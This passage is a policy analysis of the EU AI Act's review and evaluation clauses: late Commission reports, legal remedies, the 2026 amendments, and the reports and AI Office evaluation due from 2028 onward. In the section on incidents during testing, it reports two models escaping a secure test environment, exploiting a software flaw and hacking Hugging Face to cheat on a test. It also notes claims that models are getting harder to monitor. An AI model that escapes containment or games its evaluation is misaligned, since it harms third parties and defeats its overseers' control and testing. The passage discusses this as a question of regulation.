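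A citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, including unreasonable delay. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend a remedy, but can't impose one. For a late report, this may be the most practical route for people outside the institutions, because a complaint is free and the Commission has to explain itself.

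The strongest instrument is an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Parliament, the Council or a member state must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission hasn't defined its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to go to court. Individuals and companies can sue only if the Commission failed to address a binding act to them, so they can't sue over a report addressed to Parliament and the Council.

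Such cases can succeed. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a December 2013 deadline for criteria on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The court rejected the Commission's argument that it first needed to assess the likely impact. But the judgment came two years after the deadline, and the Commission adopted the criteria only in 2017.

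That is too slow for a yearly report. If Parliament had called on the Commission to act in August 2025, it could have sued by December, but the Commission would have published its report in May 2026, most likely before any judgment. Once an institution has acted, the court normally has nothing left to decide.

The court also couldn't rule that the report should have recommended a ban, only that the Commission owed Parliament a report. It couldn't easily order a legislative proposal either, because Article 112 leaves the Commission to judge whether one is needed.

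### How other review clauses have fared

Late reports are common in EU law, so the delay under Article 112 is not surprising. The Commission's first report on the General Data Protection Regulation was due in May 2020 and came out a month late. The second was due in May 2024 and came out two months late. The delay was much longer for the 1996 directive on databases, whose first report was due around the beginning of 2001 and came out in December 2005. That report found no proven economic benefit from the special right that the directive had created for database makers, but the right still exists.

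Parliament's research service publishes checklists of review clauses to help its committees track which reviews the Commission owes them. These clauses can be hard to track. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors (2018) found that their expected outcome and timing were often unclear, partly because the EU institutions lacked common definitions, and recommended that the institutions write shared guidance. Article 112 was drafted several years later, but it is still ambiguous about when its first deadline fell.

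The auditors also found that Parliament and the Council rarely responded directly to the reports they received. This matters as much as whether the reports arrive on time, because a review clause achieves little if legislators don't use the information it provides.

### Amending the Act before evaluating it

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act three years before its first full evaluation is due. Article 112 does not forbid this, but there is disagreement about whether it was sensible.

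The European Commission argued that it couldn't wait. Many member states had not designated their authorities, and the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Applying the rules on the original dates would have raised companies' costs before they had the means to comply. The Commission estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It also pointed to several rounds of consultation, among them a call for evidence on its wider package of digital laws, which drew 513 responses, and a panel of small and medium-sized companies, which drew 106.

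The Commission published a staff working document instead of an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares the options for a new law. The document sets out the reasoning, the views of stakeholders and the expected savings. The Commission said it made no impact assessment because the amendments were "technical in nature" and offered no policy options worth comparing.

Critics, including many digital rights groups, thought the proposal weakened protections that people had not yet had a chance to use. They objected to its speed and to the lack of an impact assessment. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in general, but opposed plans such as ending registration for systems that providers had judged exempt from the high-risk rules.

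The legislators' changes support the critics who dispute the claim that there were no real options. The Commission wanted to delete that registration duty, but Parliament and Council kept a simpler version. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff in AI with a task for governments, but the legislators kept a softer duty for companies. The Commission had tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. An impact assessment could have compared these options.

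The lack of an *evaluation* is a weaker objection, because an evaluation examines how rules have worked, and the high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone. Waiting until 2029 would have meant letting those rules start without standards and then studying the damage. The critics' objection is stronger for the parts of the Act that already applied, such as the duty on AI training, because there was at least some experience to examine.

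The deepfake bans complicate the argument for both sides. The Commission's staff document could not have assessed them, because the Commission had not proposed them, and its yearly report did little more than identify the gap. But if the Act could change only after a full evaluation, these systems would have stayed off the list of bans until at least 2029.

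## The reports due in 2028, 2029 and 2031

Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 but left the deadlines for the later reports unchanged. The rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The Commission will therefore have less experience with the high-risk rules to evaluate than the legislators originally planned.

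### How long the rules will have applied

The table shows how many months each set of high-risk rules will have applied at each deadline.

| Report deadline | Annex III, original dates | Annex III, new dates | Products, original dates | Products, new dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 | 48 | 36 |

The product rules start on the day the 2028 reports are due, so those reports can't include any experience with them. The Annex III rules will have applied for eight months by then, but the reports will cover less than that because the Commission has to stop collecting evidence some time before it publishes. The incident data in the first annual report ended almost a year before publication. Even with a gap of six months, the 2028 reports would cover only the first two months of the Annex III rules.

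Many systems will also stay exempt for years. Under the amended Article 111, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A provider that sold one copy before the rules started can keep selling the same model. For example, an employer could buy a CV-sorting program in 2029 that had been on sale since early 2027. If its design had not changed, neither the employer nor the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

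Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But that is a year after the full evaluation is due, so the evaluation may contain little about older systems in welfare offices and police forces.

Other parts of the Act will have applied for longer. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, when the transparency duties also began to apply.

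### Area headings and transparency in 2028

Whether Annex III needs new area headings is the question that depends least on the postponed dates. The Commission can study which harmful uses fall outside the existing eight areas whether or not the high-risk rules apply. AI companions are an obvious candidate for a new heading. It was fair to answer some questions in the first report with "too early to tell", but that would be a poor answer to this one.

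The Act has no test for adding new headings to Annex III, since Article 7 covers only use cases. The AI Office will have to provide one in its method for judging risk.

The Commission must consider whether to add to the systems covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. By August 2028 it should have almost two years of experience with those rules, although providers of older image and text generators had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to the code of practice on AI-generated content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Signing shows willingness, but the Commission will also need to know whether the marks survive when someone crops or re-uploads an image, and whether people notice the labels.

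### What the 2028 report must say about national enforcement

The 2028 report must also cover supervision and governance, including the authorities' resources, penalties, standards and new companies. Evidence on all four is thin.

**Resources.** Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems, and notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that test and certify those systems. By 17 June 2026, only nine had designated both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or one authority in place, and six had designated none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

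Even this basic count is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The total has probably risen since June. Germany was still waiting for its parliament to act then, but its network regulator now describes the country's contact point for AI in Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found contact points for only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list.

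A designated authority may still lack money and experts. Article 70 requires member states to report on their authorities' resources every two years from August 2025, so the August 2027 round should be the main source for the 2028 report. The figures will be hard to compare because member states organise the work differently. Cyprus gave all of it to one commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies, whose staff also have other duties. The Commission would need to ask how much time staff spend on the AI Act and how many of them can examine a model or a dataset.

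No national fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Authorities have only been able to enforce the original bans since August, and they can't punish breaches of the high-risk rules before December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, these authorities must report to the Commission every year, so it should learn of any fines. The report should also count the warnings and other non-monetary measures that the amended Act lets member states use, because otherwise a country that corrects companies early would look inactive.

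This part of the report covers only penalties that member states apply. The AI Office's fines fit better in the separate evaluation of the Office. They will also be easier to study, because the Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and the penalty.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament. In 2028, it will matter more whether companies had the standards early enough to use them than how many standards exist, because a company can't redesign a product around a standard that appears a month before the rules apply.

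The Commission will find it hard to count new companies, and the small and medium-sized ones among them, as Article 112 requires. The Act doesn't define "the market" here, so it is unclear whether a firm that adds a chatbot to its accounting software has entered it. Even a reliable count wouldn't show the law's effect, because investment and the price of computing power also influence how many companies start up. To isolate that effect, the Commission would need a comparison, for instance between sectors with many high-risk uses and sectors with few. The wording is also slightly out of date. The Digital Omnibus extended several reliefs to "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for medium-sized firms, but Article 112 doesn't require separate figures for them.

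### The evaluation of the AI Office

By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office functions, whether it has enough powers, and whether it needs an upgrade or more resources.

The Office's powers grew considerably in 2026, when the amended Article 75 made it the only supervisor for providers whose AI systems run on their own group's general-purpose model or belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

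A company that runs a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office, but a start-up that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model usually answers to a national authority. Even when a provider builds a system on its own model, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

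For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The number of these requests and how often the Office declined them would be useful evidence in 2028.

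The Office's resources are less certain. The new Article 64(3) provides for "adequate resources" for the Office to enforce the Act, but it sets no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure. The EU's next seven-year budget is due to begin in January 2028, seven months before the evaluation, so most of the money will already have been allocated if the Commission finds that the Office needs many more staff.

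Public staffing figures cover only part of the Office. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit, probably the same one, at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). The article appears to treat the 36 as the EU's entire central enforcement team, which overstates the shortage. Still, 36 people are few to supervise companies that release new models every few months.

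Members of Parliament have criticised the enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party, said it was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Technology commissioner Virkkunen has said the EU will keep enforcing its rules and has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations.

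The Office has done more than the critics suggest, though little of it is visible. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. These are reasonable first steps, and four months is too short to call the enforcement a failure.

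Two years may also be too short. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed the first fine in December 2025. At that speed, if the AI Office had opened a case in August 2026, it would finish just as the evaluation was due. The evaluation may have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether the Office has tested a model itself and whether companies report incidents before journalists do.

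The Commission also has a conflict of interest, because it must evaluate its own AI Office. It must consider other bodies' views, but it writes the conclusions. An outside audit would make a favourable finding more credible.

### Energy standards and codes of conduct

The Commission must also report in August 2028 on progress on standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. By October 2026, it had not asked the standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

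The first standard for high-risk AI systems appeared 41 months after the Commission's request. If the Commission asked for an energy standard in January 2027 and it took equally long, the standard would appear in June 2030, almost two years after the 2028 report.

The report could still be useful, because the Commission must also assess whether further measures are needed, including binding ones. The Commission can draw on the technical documentation that the Act requires for most general-purpose models, which includes their known or estimated energy consumption. But without a common method, one company might count only the final training run while another includes failed experiments. A binding limit would then favour companies that left out more of their energy use, so it would be more sensible to start by requiring them all to measure it in the same way.

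The evidence on voluntary codes of conduct may be even weaker. The Act doesn't require anyone to register these codes, so the Commission will first have to find them. The 180 signatories mentioned above don't count here because they signed the separate codes of *practice* for general-purpose models and AI-generated content.

Companies also have little reason to adopt a voluntary code yet. A company that did so today would be applying requirements that aren't binding on anyone, mostly without standards to explain them. If companies with codes have fewer problems in 2028, that may be because careful companies are more likely to sign. To measure a code's effect, the Commission would have to compare the same companies before and after they adopted it.

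### The full evaluation in 2029

The evaluation due in August 2029 covers the whole Act. The Commission will have to assess whether the rules reduce harm and cover the right systems, and what they cost.

The postponement at least gives the Commission time to collect data before the Annex III rules start. In 2027 it could record, for example, how often recruitment software rejects qualified older applicants and how many of them successfully challenge the rejection. Without such a baseline, nobody will be able to tell in 2029 whether the rules changed anything.

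Because older systems are exempt, some hiring programs on sale in 2029 will have to meet the new rules and others won't. The Commission could also compare the two groups' error rates and costs, although newer programs may be better for other reasons. The comparison could show whether providers are leaving old designs unchanged to stay exempt, which would point to a serious flaw in the law.

The 2029 evaluation is also the first that must cover the safety duties of general-purpose model providers. The annual assessment leaves them out. Several of the other reports deal with these models, but only in part:

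- the 2028 report on supervision and governance covers how the EU supervises the models
- the 2028 evaluation of the AI Office covers its powers and staff
- the 2028 energy report covers standards for developing the models
- the 2031 assessment covers enforcement of the duties

The Commission can propose an amendment at any time, without waiting for these reports. It can also use delegated acts to adjust the thresholds for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose providers have the strictest safety duties. Outside Article 112, the Commission and the AI Board must regularly check whether the code of practice for general-purpose models is achieving its aims. These checks cover how well companies meet their existing duties, and the code can't extend the law.

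### Incidents during testing

An incident in July 2026 shows why that matters. According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test.

If a released model had done this, it would clearly have been a matter for the AI Office. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, which is why, according to Uuk, the New York Times placed the breach in a legal grey area. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally means planned trials, and OpenAI hadn't planned for its models to leave the test environment. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission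 can evaluate models before release, but this is of limited use if the provider's duties haven't started.

The question for 2029 is whether some safety duties should begin during testing. The main argument for this is that a model still being tested did Hugging Face the same harm as a released model would have. The main argument against is that developers run such tests to discover dangerous behaviour, and heavy obligations could lead them to test less. The Act also might not cover some tests, because it applies to companies that offer models in the EU, and a lab may test a model in California without ever releasing it in Europe.

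A narrow rule would avoid much of this difficulty. It could require developers that sell in the EU to isolate their most capable models during tests and report any escape within days. It would not affect ordinary research, though the EU would still struggle to enforce it abroad.

The Commission is already collecting relevant evidence. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims independently. That would also help the evaluation, because a review based only on the companies' own accounts would be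 weak.

The models are improving quickly, so three years is a long time to wait for an answer. If the companies' replies confirm that the exemption leaves a gap, the Commission would have good reason to propose an amendment before 2029.

### The 2031 assessment and a possible EU agency

The assessment due in August 2031 covers only enforcement. It will be the first report that can draw on a reasonable record: almost four years of the Annex III rules, three years of the product rules and five years of the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Older systems for public authorities will have had to comply for only a year.

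In 2029 and 2031, the Commission must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix shortcomings in enforcement. Such an agency could take over some or all of the work of the AI Office and the national authorities.

One practical argument for an agency is that national enforcement is uneven. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes how hard it is for regulators to cooperate across borders and sectors. A small country may never be able to hire enough specialists to examine complex systems, but an agency could employ one team of them for all member states.

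Independence is a stronger argument for a separate agency. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and wants to attract investment. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage. An agency with its own director and budget would be less exposed to that pressure, though it would still depend on the EU institutions for money.

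However, the EU already has a central enforcer, and it would take years to agree on an agency, choose its seat and recruit staff. The reasons that Parliament and the Council gave for the new Article 75 also count against a full transfer of powers. They left some systems with national authorities because those authorities already supervise the sectors concerned, and they gave the AI Office the large platforms because the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act. An agency would again separate the supervision of AI from the supervision of those sectors and platforms.

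EU case law also limits how much discretion the institutions can give an agency. It still allows some enforcement powers, and the EU's financial markets authority can fine credit rating agencies, for example. But the legislators would have to define an AI agency's powers narrowly, and decisions about new kinds of risk from AI models are hard to define in advance.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that more staff for the AI Office and the national authorities would solve more problems than a new agency would. A new agency could become the better option if the Office gets the staff and still avoids difficult cases for political reasons. The 2029 evaluation may come too early to tell, because few cases about high-risk systems will have reached a final decision by then. The Commission will be better able to judge in its 2031 assessment, if it is willing to examine its own independence.
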